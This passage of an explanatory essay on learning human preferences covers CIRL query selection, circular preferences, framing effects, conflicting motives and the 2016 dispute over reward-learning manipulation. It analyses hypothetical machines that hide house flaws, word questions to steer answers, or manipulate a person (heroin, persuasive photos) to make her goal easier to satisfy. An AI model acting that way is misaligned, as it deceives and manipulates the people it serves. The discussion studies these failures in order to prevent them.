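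Ordinary reasoning models did not find this balance on their own. They asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised their reasoning effort, and the extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing the answer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead trained a model to maximise accuracy minus a penalty for each question and each word of its answer. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the model can assume the user means the men's team, answer for both teams, or ask. Asking is worthwhile when it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for the question. The trained model adjusted even to penalties it had not seen in training, whereas models that were only told the penalties in their prompt failed to adjust, even when they reasoned step by step.

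REVOIR plans only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked how realistic their simulated user was by comparing it with human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also performed well with an inattentive simulated user. But an inattentive user still has one intent, and neither test involved a person whose answers conflict.

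### Comparisons that people can answer

Researchers in robotics have tried these rules on people. In a typical study, a robot shows someone two ways of moving, asks which is better, and infers how much the person cares about features such as speed or distance from obstacles. An early rule, *volume removal*, favours questions whose answers the robot rates as equally likely. But two identical movements meet this standard perfectly, and the rule tends to pick pairs that a person can hardly tell apart. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) illustrates this with two near-identical robot paths.

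*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaced volume removal with information gain, which one can also write as

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function)

The second term measures the noise in the person's own answers. With two identical paths, the robot is entirely unsure what she will say, but so is she, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. In the flight example, the gain is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits, as before. The rule therefore favors questions that are hard for the robot to predict and easy for the person to answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. With information gain, the robot learned faster, and participants gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

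Even an easy and informative question can mislead the person about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away dishes that knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative comparison may be between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that doesn't. The robot learns about height from either choice, but someone watching would conclude that it is still unsure about stacking.

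Their remedy adds a second term to the score:

score = information gain + λ × (probability the person gives, after seeing the question, to what the robot has really learned)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the designer gives her understanding. To compute the new term, the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that a person thinks the robot is sure of whatever stays the same across the options and unsure of whatever varies. They also assume that the person remembers only the last few questions.

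In a laboratory study with ten people, the robot's final behaviour matched participants' wishes about as well under the combined rule as under pure information gain, and participants found the combined rule's questions easier and more revealing. Ten other people then took part in two tasks. In one, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve purely informative questions, participants couldn't tell which of three preferences the robot had learned, whereas with the combined rule they correctly identified the cup preference as the missing one. In the other, participants could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve, while with the combined rule they stopped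 after about six.

The study had only twenty participants, and one of them changed preferences several times, so the experimenters could not tell when that participant's robot was ready. The finding still matters for CIRL because a person can teach well only if she knows what the robot believes.

Some participants said that they didn't know which part of a comparison to judge, for instance when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot tells people which part to judge. It first learns from demonstrations, in which people attend to some features and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, starts afresh on the person, and assumes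 that irrelevant objects don't matter. Because it chooses questions by information gain, it then asks about the neglected feature. With each comparison, it says what it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on that.

In simulation, this starting belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the starting belief and the message each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. But the update assumes that the person ignores every feature the message leaves out. If she is still thinking about the laptop, the robot will attribute her choice to the wrong feature. The message also frames the question, since it changes what she notices without changing the two paths.

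### Preferences that run in a circle

All these methods assume that some reward function explains the answers. An example from the first discussions of CIRL in 2016 shows what can happen when none does. A person choosing between two options picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, a circular pattern that real people show in some choices between gambles. When she sees all three, she picks A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3. The machine starts out considering two reward functions equally likely, and showing all three options carries a 1-point penalty.

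| Hypothesis | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| θ₁ | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If the machine assumed perfectly rational choices, a pick of A over B would be impossible under both hypotheses, and the machine could not update on it. Its answer model therefore needs some noise, but the original example doesn't specify how much. The calculation below, which is not part of that example, uses the noisily rational formula with β = 0.5 to compare three ways of asking six questions.

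| Machine's queries | Person's answers | Final belief in θ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| B or C, six times | B every time | over 99.99% |
| A, B or C, six times | A once, B twice, C three times | 8% |
| Each of the three pairs, twice | A over B, B over C, C over A, both times | 50% |

The same person, answering as they usually would, leads the machine to opposite conclusions or to none, depending on which menus the machine chose. Each pick of B over C multiplies the odds of θ₀ by about 12. With the full menu, a pick of B has the same effect, a pick of C divides the odds by about 12, and a pick of A leaves them unchanged. Six answers with A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3 contain one more C than B, so θ₁ comes out ahead, and its lead grows with more queries.

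With the three pairs, the picks cancel out. Choosing A over B is unlikely under both hypotheses, but more so under θ₀ (0.7%) than under θ₁ (7.6%), so it divides the odds of θ₀ by about 11.3. Choosing C over A divides them by another 1.07. Together, the two choices divide the odds by about 12, which undoes the effect of choosing B over C. The cancellation is exact for any β because the two hypotheses are mirror images of each other.

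A machine choosing its own queries would not ask all three pairs. Before the first answer, the information gains are:

- B or C: 0.61 bits
- A, B or C: 0.61 bits
- A or B: 0.03 bits
- A or C: 0.03 bits

Both hypotheses rank A last, so a question that pairs A with one other option looks almost useless. The full menu gains as much as "B or C?", but asking it subtracts one more point. Value of information gives the same ranking, since either of the top two queries improves the outcome by about 2.1 points before the subtraction for asking. So the machine asks "B or C?", gets the answer B, and becomes 92% sure of θ₀. If it asks again, the same query still scores best and gets the same answer. Because the machine never offers A, it never sees the conflict and becomes more confident.

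The problem lies in how a CIRL machine interprets answers, as well as in which question it asks. The machine may have an accurate model of the world that predicts every one of this person's circular choices, including A over B. But when it updates its belief about the reward function, it still assumes that she plays the optimal strategy for that reward function, even if its predictions contradict this.

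A person who is noisily rational or slightly biased still leads the machine to the right reward function, so the noisy players that Fisac and colleagues modelled cause no such trouble. Circular preferences are different, because they reappear every time one asks. Lack of ability can also mislead the machine. Suppose a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but needs a hint. A machine that assumes she could solve it alone will take her giving up as a sign that she doesn't want to, and if giving hints has any downside, it will never offer one. If a machine builds houses and hides their flaws, the same assumption can lead it to conclude that people enjoy being deceived.

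### Asking questions that look redundant

The simplest protection against errors in the machine's model is to ask some questions whose answers the model already predicts with confidence. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) explains why a machine that chooses its own data needs this more than one that receives data passively. A machine that chooses its data uses its model both to select the data and to interpret them, so an error in the model damages both steps.

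Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the machine's prediction error that grows with the mismatch between the cases it learns from and those it will meet in use. They measure the mismatch by the largest ratio between how often a case comes up in use and how often it came up in learning. If the three pairs come up equally often in this person's life, and the machine spends 80% of its questions on B or C and 10% on each of the other pairs, the ratio is about 3.3. If it never asks about A, the ratio is infinite and the proof no longer limits the error. The proof covers predictions of a numerical quantity, so it applies to choices between options only by analogy. Tang and colleagues also propose a scoring rule that rewards questions for being both representative and informative, and favours data likely to counteract the model's bias. In their experiments it beat rules based on only informativeness,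 only representativeness, or both. A designer who wants something simpler can set aside a fixed share of queries, say one in five, and draw them at random from the choices the user faces.

The machine can then check the answers for circles. In the example, either hypothesis gives this person's circle a probability of only about 0.6%, so a machine that tracks how well its best hypothesis predicted the answers would detect a problem. One circle is weak evidence in a large population, because noise alone would produce one, in either direction, in about 1.1% of people who fit one of the hypotheses. But if the machine asks the three questions again, the chance that noise produces the same circle twice is about 1 in 30,000. The number of checks grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options make 45 pairs and 120 possible three-way circles, so it makes sense to begin with the options that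 the machine is about to act on.

A designer can also give the machine a hypothesis for the case where no reward function fits. Suppose it starts with a 5% belief that the person chooses between any two options at random and splits the rest evenly between θ₀ and θ₁. Its first question is still B or C. After she has picked B twice, its belief in the extra hypothesis has fallen to 3%, but the most informative question is now A or B, at 0.06 bits against 0.04 for B or C. She picks A, and the machine's belief that neither reward function fits her jumps to 68%. Three questions have exposed the conflict that six questions about B and C did not. The random hypothesis describes this person poorly, since her choices follow a consistent pattern, but including it is enough to reveal the problem.

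The designer must also give a machine that chooses questions by value of information something useful to do when it discovers that no reward function fits, such as leaving the choice to the person. If the machine will hand over B or C regardless, the discovery has no value to it, and the question about A isn't worth asking.

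## Wording the question, and which part of the person answers

The person with circular preferences taught the machine different things depending on which options it showed her. A machine can also get opposite answers from one person by offering the same options in different words. Jan Kulveit's explanation is that people have several conflicting motives, and the wording of a question affects which one determines the answer. Filan introduces him in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) as the co-founder of a research group that works on systems composed of humans and AIs.

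### A person as several interacting parts

*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (Kulveit, 2018) starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The brain can also make a prediction come true by moving the body, so the same machinery produces action. In this account, a motive is a subsystem that tracks some quantity, predicts a desirable level for it, and signals an error when the actual level differs. One subsystem may track hunger and another social status, though tracking status takes far more computation.

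Kulveit calls this a best guess and warns that he has no formal training in neuroscience. His argument about value learning depends only on the weaker claim that a person's choices result from the interaction of several motives with different aims.

Even if each motive has its own reward function, the whole person may not have one. Kulveit illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Sometimes both defect, and sometimes only one does. An observer who records only these outcomes and treats the pair as a single agent will generally find no well-behaved preferences behind them. When both players defect, the "agent" ends up with an outcome that both players rank below mutual cooperation.

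The part of the traveller that is saving for a flat might veto the direct flight, while the part that wants to arrive rested vetoes the cheap one. The fare goes up while she hesitates, which suits neither part. Kulveit also points out that inner conflict can keep a person from expressing approval or disapproval at all. A machine that records only her final choices can't tell whether she was torn or bored.

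He expects a person to look more like someone with a single reward function when one part is in control or when the parts can bargain with each other, though a bargain may not last.

### Four meanings of alignment with such a person

If a person is made of parts, Kulveit argues, aligning a machine with her can mean at least four things:

- The machine fits what her mind produces, such as her approval, without asking her anything. Only the result of her inner conflict counts.
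- The machine fits what her mind produces and also asks her questions. Kulveit puts CIRL here.
- The machine fits the whole system, including the way the parts reach a decision. A large neural network trained on human data to predict what she would want might do this.
- The machine tries to do what she wants it to do, and has to work out what that means.

He objects to the version with questions because a machine can word its queries to get an answer from one part of the person instead of another, or to give some parts more power in the decision. If the parts disagree, the results could be quite arbitrary, and the machine has a lot of power to manipulate them. The problem remains without questions, because a machine that learns from the person's reactions can choose an action because it will please one part of her, and the action then works like a question.

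The conscious, narrating part of the mind answers questions put in words, and Kulveit suspects that this part is especially occupied with social rules and with justifying behaviour to others. A machine that only talked to it might learn mostly the norms of the person's society. Many individual preferences may also be preferences for fitting in with other people, based on a mental simulation of what those people want. If so, "Where would you like to go?" and "Where would you and your sister like to go?" may prompt different simulations, even when the sister is coming either way.

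*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) reduces a person to three components: a set of parts with different goals, a model of the world that the parts share, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into actions. "What she wants" could then refer to the output of the mechanism, to the wants of the separate parts, or to the output of a better mechanism that leaves no part worse off than it needs to be. A designer has to choose among these, and so decide how to combine the parts, once answers conflict. The wording of a question matters earlier, because it affects the mechanism while she is answering.

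### The same traveller under two wordings

Kulveit's argument contains no numbers. A small model, which comes from none of these sources, shows how large the effect could be. The traveller has two parts, and each assigns a reward to the cheap trip and to the direct one. For the saving part, the cheap trip is worth 2 points more than the direct one (a gap of +2), and for the resting part it is worth 2 points less (−2).

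The wording sets the weight of each part. "Which trip suits your budget?" gives the saving part a weight of 0.8 and the resting part 0.2. "Which trip would leave you fresh on arrival?" reverses the weights. Both questions offer the same two trips and show the same facts about them. Under the budget wording, the gap that drives her choice is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

and under the arrival wording it is −1.2. With β = 1, the noisily rational formula gives the chance that she picks the cheap trip as 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%, under the budget wording and 23% under the arrival wording.

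Now suppose the assistant assumes a single reward function and ignores wording. After many answers, it settles on the reward gap that reproduces the share of cheap trips it has seen.

| Wordings the assistant used | Share of cheap trips | Gap it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget only | 77% | +1.2 |
| Three quarters budget, one quarter arrival | 63% | +0.55 |
| Half of each | 50% | 0 |
| Arrival only | 23% | −1.2 |

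More data won't correct the error. After 100 answers to the budget wording, the assistant's 95% range for the gap is about 0.7 to 1.7, so it is confident that she prefers the cheap trip. With the other wording, it would be equally confident of the opposite. Mixing the wordings evenly gives a gap of 0, the same estimate as for somebody who finds the trips equally good. That person would be content with either booking, but part of this traveller will object to whatever the assistant books.

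An assistant that recorded the wording beside each answer would notice the difference between 77% and 23%, but it still couldn't work out how strongly each part feels. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with gaps of +2 and −2 produce these percentages, but so do weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with gaps of +6 and −6. In the first case her motives are mild and the wording has a large effect, while in the second the wording barely shifts the balance between two very strong motives. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs independent evidence about either the motives or the effect of the wording, for example from a situation in which only one motive is at stake.

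The model also doesn't determine which weights are really hers. Equal weights are an assumption of the person who built the model, even though they may look neutral.

### Diseases and bets

Shifts as large as the one in the model occur in experiments. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, people imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

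The two versions seem to describe the same programmes, and the gamble saves 200 people on average in both. When the question was worded in terms of people saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% when it was worded in terms of people dying. A learner using the noisily rational formula with β = 1 would infer a gap of +0.9 in favour of certainty from the first group and −1.3 from the second, close to the two-part traveller's +1.2 and −1.2.

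Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show any individual changing her mind. But if the groups were alike, at least half the people would have answered differently under the other wording. When a machine learns one reward function from many people's pooled answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the shift in the group is enough to cause the error.

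Later studies found an effect in the same direction, but smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem and a dozen other experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original study. An effect of 0.60 corresponds to roughly 63% of people choosing the certain option under one wording and 37% under the other. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 papers with almost 30,000 participants and found a small to moderate average effect.

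Researchers also dispute whether the two disease questions state the same facts. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the saving version, and someone who prefers it there is responding to information. When Mandel made clear that the numbers were exact, the framing effect disappeared. Before concluding that different answers come from conflicting motives, a designer can state quantities completely, for instance that 200 people will live and 400 will die.

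Changing the form of the answer can have an effect like that of changing the words. The Las Vegas gamblers whom Slovic described, who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, were repeating a result that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had obtained with students in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4, with a 1% chance of losing $1
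- a 33% chance of winning $16, with a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets, one safer and one riskier, are each worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose between the bets in six such pairs and later named a selling price for each bet separately. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people setting a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward too little, while giving more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

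The economists Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that preference reversals came from careless answers to hypothetical questions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* they paid people according to their decisions, and the reversals persisted. This suggests that even when a user takes an assistant's question seriously and has money at stake, the answer can depend on whether the assistant asked "which?" or "how much?".

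None of these experiments shows that the mind contains parts in Kulveit's sense. Chance and prize are features of a bet, and the form of the question may direct attention to one of them. The two-part model fits both accounts, because it requires only two considerations and a wording that shifts the weight between them.

### Parts that take turns

In the model, both parts influence every answer, but they might instead take turns. If the saving part answers alone 80% of the time under the budget wording, the traveller picks the cheap trip 73% of the time. The blended version gives 77%, so the assistant could hardly distinguish the two versions using only her answers to that one question.

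Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, studied a case of this kind in driving. A car cuts in sharply, and the driver at first prefers to slow down and let it in. Being cut off frustrates her, so the next time she would rather close the gap. A learner that assumes one reward function treats the change as noise. Basu and colleagues model her with a separate reward function for each mood and a rule for how events move her between moods. The rule compares how well each mood would have served her in the situation she just faced. After being cut off, she may think that an aggressive driver would have kept closer to the car in front, which makes a switch to aggression more likely but not certain.

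An assistant can't detect such moods by asking isolated questions. Basu and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins that comparisons between two options are enough to learn a single reward function but not a mixture of two. For example, if the traveller's two parts are in charge equally often, she picks each trip half the time, just as an indifferent person would. But if the assistant asks again while the same part is still in charge, she will repeat her answer 79% of the time, while an indifferent person would do so only 50% of the time.

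Basu and colleagues therefore ask questions in linked sequences. The person first watches a short clip of traffic, which sets her mood. She then chooses between two ways for the car to continue, and then between two continuations of the one she picked. Because the second choice follows directly from the first, it shows how the first experience affected her. The clip openly influences the state in which she answers, whereas the wording of the traveller's question did so without notice.

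In simulation, the method recovered the reward functions of both moods, even when the simulated drivers answered noisily, and it learned faster about the mood that came up more often. But the simulations ran for 600 queries or more, each with two choices, far more than a real user would put up with.

The test with people gave less support to the theory of moods. Ten participants answered the linked questions and then rated how much they would like to ride in cars that drove according to the learned rewards. They preferred these cars to ones with altered or random rewards. But the two moods learned for each person were nearly the same, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart, and the ratings didn't depend significantly on mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving limits how much moods can differ, and that a simulated road may not make anybody angry. It's also possible that one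 reward function was good enough for these ten people on this task.

### When the impulsive part supplies the data

Even a machine that asks no questions learns more about some parts of a person than others, because it has to rely on whatever behaviour it can record. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user of a media platform as two systems. A reflective "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1" determines how long the engagement lasts. After each item, the platform updates its belief about the user's type, much as a CIRL machine does, but the platform wants long engagement and doesn't share the user's reward.

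In one of Shirali's examples, a person at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts playing those songs, she listens for longer. The platform therefore has an incentive to play the singer, and her listening time supports that choice. Her reflective side can object only by refusing to listen, and then she misses whatever she would have enjoyed.

Whether refusing pays depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose that calm music is worth 10 points to her per step, the singer is worth 8, and she discounts each later step by γ. If she always accepts the singer, she gets

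8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8 ÷ (1 − γ)

If she refuses once and the platform switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and 10 in every later step:

0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Refusing is better when 10γ is more than 8, so γ has to exceed 0.8. Shirali converts γ into an effective horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to her. The general condition for refusing is

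horizon > (reward of the good item) ÷ (reward of the good item − reward of the tempting item)

Here the critical horizon is 10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9 points, it would be 10 steps. The more the singer is worth, the longer the user's horizon must be for her to correct the platform. A user with a horizon shorter than the critical one accepts the singer every time, so the platform's model of her never improves.

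The condition applies when users like her are too rare to change the platform's default. If enough users share her taste and turn the singer down often enough, the platform starts with calm music, and she needs no patience.

Shirali then adds a button that takes the user a little effort to press and brings her no direct benefit, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Only someone who really wants calm music would bother to press it, so the platform learns from a click what it would have learned from a refusal. She no longer has to give up the singer entirely, though she still has to listen seldom enough that playing the singer isn't worthwhile for the platform. If a session with the singer lasts twice as long as one with calm music, she can accept the singer just under half the time. If clicking takes away 0.5 points, the step in which she signals is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 3.5 points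 instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25.

Shirali proves these results for a model and doesn't test them on people. The model assumes that the user knows her own rewards, that the platform knows how each type of user behaves, and that her interests stay fixed during a session. Within those limits, the results suggest giving the reflective part, system 2, its own way to answer. A travel assistant that learns from the time its user spends looking at hotel photographs will get its answers mainly from system 1. A "not for this trip" button next to the photographs lets system 2 answer as well.

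### How much the parts matter

The most practical objection to all this is that treating a person as one agent is often accurate enough, and Kulveit partly accepts it. In narrow domains, such as exchanging shares for money, people behave fairly consistently. They are much less consistent when very different motives are involved. Many people will trade money, free time and friendship against one another at very different rates in different situations. Booking a trip is one of the harder cases because it involves weighing money against sleep and time with family.

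Another objection, from a commenter on Kulveit's post, is that if the mind were a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, that would be "a win", because a machine could serve them all once somebody had found a fair way to divide the benefits. This would be good news if the parts were stable and their strengths measurable, but the two-part model shows that answers alone may not reveal their strengths. Kulveit and Hadshar also say that parts can only sometimes be usefully described as agents. Kulveit finds that psychologists tend to describe sub-personalities as nearly complete people, while the parts in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* are often as simple as logic gates, and he knows of no account that gets the complexity right. A designer is safer treating the parts as weights that vary with the question.

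The evidence on experience is more reassuring. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), List gave visitors and dealers at a sports memorabilia show one of two items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If the item they received first made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. The dealers were hardly influenced by which item they received first, whereas ordinary visitors tended to keep it.

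If that carries over to travel, an assistant can probably word its questions about a user's monthly trip to head office in any way. But its wording could decide where she goes on her first long holiday with a new partner, because she has no routine for that trip and several of her motives are likely to conflict.

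## Keeping the machine from steering the answers

The two-part traveller picked the cheap trip 77% of the time when the assistant asked about her budget, and 23% when it asked how fresh she would feel on arrival. An assistant that can predict this effect may also have a reason to prefer one answer. *Steering* means choosing a question or an action for the answer it will produce rather than for what the answer will reveal.

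### Learning an answer and causing one

Suppose the assistant treats each pick as conclusive evidence of what she wants. If she picks the cheap trip, it concludes that she cares about price and gives itself 8 points, as in the first flight example. If she picks the direct flight, it concludes that she cares about changes and gives itself 10. It then averages 0.77 × 8 + 0.23 × 10 = 8.5 points if it asks about the budget, and 0.23 × 8 + 0.77 × 10 = 9.5 if it asks about arrival. The assistant gains a point by asking about arrival, although the trips and the traveller are the same in both cases.

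A machine that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to gain this way. In the first flight example, it started at 50% for "cares about price" and expected to move to 92% or 8% with equal probability, which averages to 50%. The average equals the starting belief whatever the machine asks, a property called conservation of expected evidence. If a machine knows in advance which way a question will move its belief, it is at least partly causing the answer.

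The property holds only under the machine's own forecast of how people will answer. If that forecast is wrong, the machine's belief can still drift in the same direction every time.

### A house with hidden flaws

An example from the 2016 discussions of CIRL shows how this drift can happen. A machine builds houses, and a person approves each one or has it torn down. Only 80% of its houses are flawless. It can build honestly, leaving any flaws in plain sight, or manipulatively, hiding them every time. An honest house that she approves is worth 10, and any house that she rejects is worth 0. A manipulative house that she approves is worth 11 if she likes manipulation and −100 if she hates it, but the machine doesn't know which is true.

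The example's conclusion is that the machine will manipulate, but it omits the arithmetic, and the result depends on what the −100 penalty covers. Read literally, the penalty applies to every manipulative house the person approves. The example also mentions the danger of approving a flawed house, so the penalty may apply only to flawed ones. In that case, the table assumes that a flawless house is worth the usual 10 to someone who hates manipulation. The table gives the average value of one house to a CIRL machine, which expects the person to play her best strategy and so to reject any house that would incur the penalty.

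| The person | Honest house | Manipulative house, penalty on all | Manipulative house, penalty on flawed ones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates manipulation | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Likes manipulation | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Either, with equal probability | 8 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

On the literal reading, a manipulative house is worth 11 times the probability that she likes manipulation. It beats an honest one only if that probability is above 8/11, or about 73%, so at 50-50 the machine builds an honest house. If the penalty covers only flawed houses, the manipulative house is better at any probability above zero, including 50-50, because the machine expects her to catch every flaw.

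The 73% threshold applies to a machine that builds one house. A machine that will build three or more does better, even on the literal reading, by trying manipulation once to see how she reacts. The trial loses an average of 2.5 points. The machine gains an average of 1.5 points on each later house, because half the time it learns that it can earn 11 points instead of 8.

A real person doesn't reject the flawed houses, because she can't see the flaws. On the literal reading, a single approval convinces the machine that she likes manipulation. If the penalty covers only flawed houses, and the machine can't tell which houses are flawed, it expects someone who hates manipulation to approve 80% of all houses and someone who likes it to approve every one. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that she likes it by 1.25. Starting from even odds, ten approvals raise the probability to 90% and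 twenty raise it to 99%. If she hates manipulation, each house gives her an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, whereas an honest one would have given her 8.

The original definition of CIRL contributes to the mistake because it lets both players see the whole state of the world, so no flaw can be hidden from either of them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a version in which each player has separate observations and the person acts on what she has observed so far. A machine playing that game could at least represent the possibility that she approved the house because she couldn't see the crack.

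### The dispute of 2016

The house-builder misleads itself unintentionally, but Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a machine scored by the reward function it learns will try to learn one that is easy to satisfy. If it assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate them, it can force someone to confirm whatever goal suits it. He argued that richer models of human error would not help, because the machine would manipulate those too, defining "bias" to its own advantage.

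Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, two other alignment researchers, replied that CIRL doesn't work this way, because it treats the person's reward function as fixed before the machine acts. In Taylor's example, a machine thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving her heroin is worth +5 if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and withholding it is worth 0. The machine expects her to report her preference truthfully 80% of the time, whether or not she gets the drug.

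Giving her the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the machine doesn't. It also can't expect to gain by shifting its own belief that she likes the drug. It expects her to say "I like it" 44% of the time, which would raise that belief to 73%, and "I don't" 56% of the time, which would lower it to 14%, so the average is still 40%.

The result changes if the machine uses one model to predict her words and another to interpret them. Suppose the first model predicts that anyone given heroin will say she likes it, while the second still treats that statement as 80% reliable. The machine then expects to end up 73% sure that she likes heroin. At that probability, giving her the drug has an expected value of 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3, so the machine gives it to her. Taylor wrote out such a design as a guess at what Armstrong meant, and said that as far as she knew nobody had proposed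 it as a good way to learn human values.

Christiano argued that if the machine takes a person's statement as evidence, it must be overlooking its own influence on the statement, so it has no reason to exert that influence. He said he could not construct any Bayesian agent that manipulates in the way Armstrong described. Such manipulation would appear only if a designer either dictated how the machine updates on its observations without modelling where they come from, or let the person's preferences depend on the machine's actions. He did not expect designers to do either.

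Armstrong answered that he had in mind a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational, not the two-model machine. Such a machine can explain everything a person does by giving her a reward function with odd clauses, such as "wants heroin if somebody has forced it on her". That function correctly predicts her behaviour before and after the injection. The machine never has to change its belief about her reward function, and according to that belief the injection does her good. He also thought that most proposals for learning values, including those based on approval, break the condition that preferences must not depend on what the machine does.

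Christiano's reply removes the incentive to steer from a machine with a single model and a fixed reward function. It doesn't prevent the drift in the house example, where the machine forecasts an average belief of 50% but real people raise that belief with every approval. Christiano himself called it very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences, and doubted that anyone would manage it.

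### A first move that sets the goal

Armstrong later restated his argument within the game, in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. In the first step, the person's actions have no effect and neither player receives any reward. The machine can take one manipulative action, such as trickery, propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If it does, she will pursue reward function B from then on, and otherwise she will pursue A. The machine has enough information about people to predict this.

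For the travel assistant, the manipulative action might be a month of business-class photographs. Without them the traveller wants cheap trips, and the best one available is worth 8 to her. With them she wants business class, and the best trip is worth 10. The machine can interpret her in three ways:

- She really wants cheap trips, and the photographs led her astray. Most people would probably say this, but her behaviour alone doesn't establish it, and a machine that could already recognise all its manipulative actions would not have the problem.
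- She wants whatever she ends up pursuing. The machine then chooses her goal with its first action, and it chooses business class because 10 is more than 8.
- She has had one compound reward function all along: cheap trips if nobody shows her the photographs, and business class if somebody does.

The compound reading meets Christiano and Taylor's condition, since her reward function never changes. The machine only learns it, yet still shows her the photographs because 10 is more than 8. Fixing her values before the machine's first move therefore isn't enough to keep it from steering her answers if those values can include a clause about what the machine does.

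Armstrong considers a partial fix, in which the designer rescales A and B until the best outcome under each has the same value, so that the machine has no reason to prefer either. Rescaling is harmless because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change what someone pursuing it would do. But the machine would first have to recognise her reward function as a compound. Armstrong shows that the plain reward functions can be rewritten as compounds of others, so "compound" is not a natural category that a machine could find by itself. A preference for simple explanations may not help either, because someone who has been forcibly injected with heroin looks a lot like a machine for stimulating opioid receptors, which is a much simpler model than a human being.

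A reader of the post traced the problem to the definition of CIRL, in which both players can see the state, so the state cannot include what is in the person's mind. To represent manipulation, the game would need a hidden state for her mind and a rule for how the machine's actions change it.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Four years after the dispute, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned the two sides' intuitions into definitions. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after each possible history of actions and observations.

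A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the machine's actions merely help it find out which world it is in. In symbols:

P(reward function | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

A process is *unriggable* if the reward function it produces, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy the machine follows. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to reward functions.

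The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if that is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1. The type of learning depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

| The child's belief about the parents | Type of learning | What choosing a parent changes |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Nothing |
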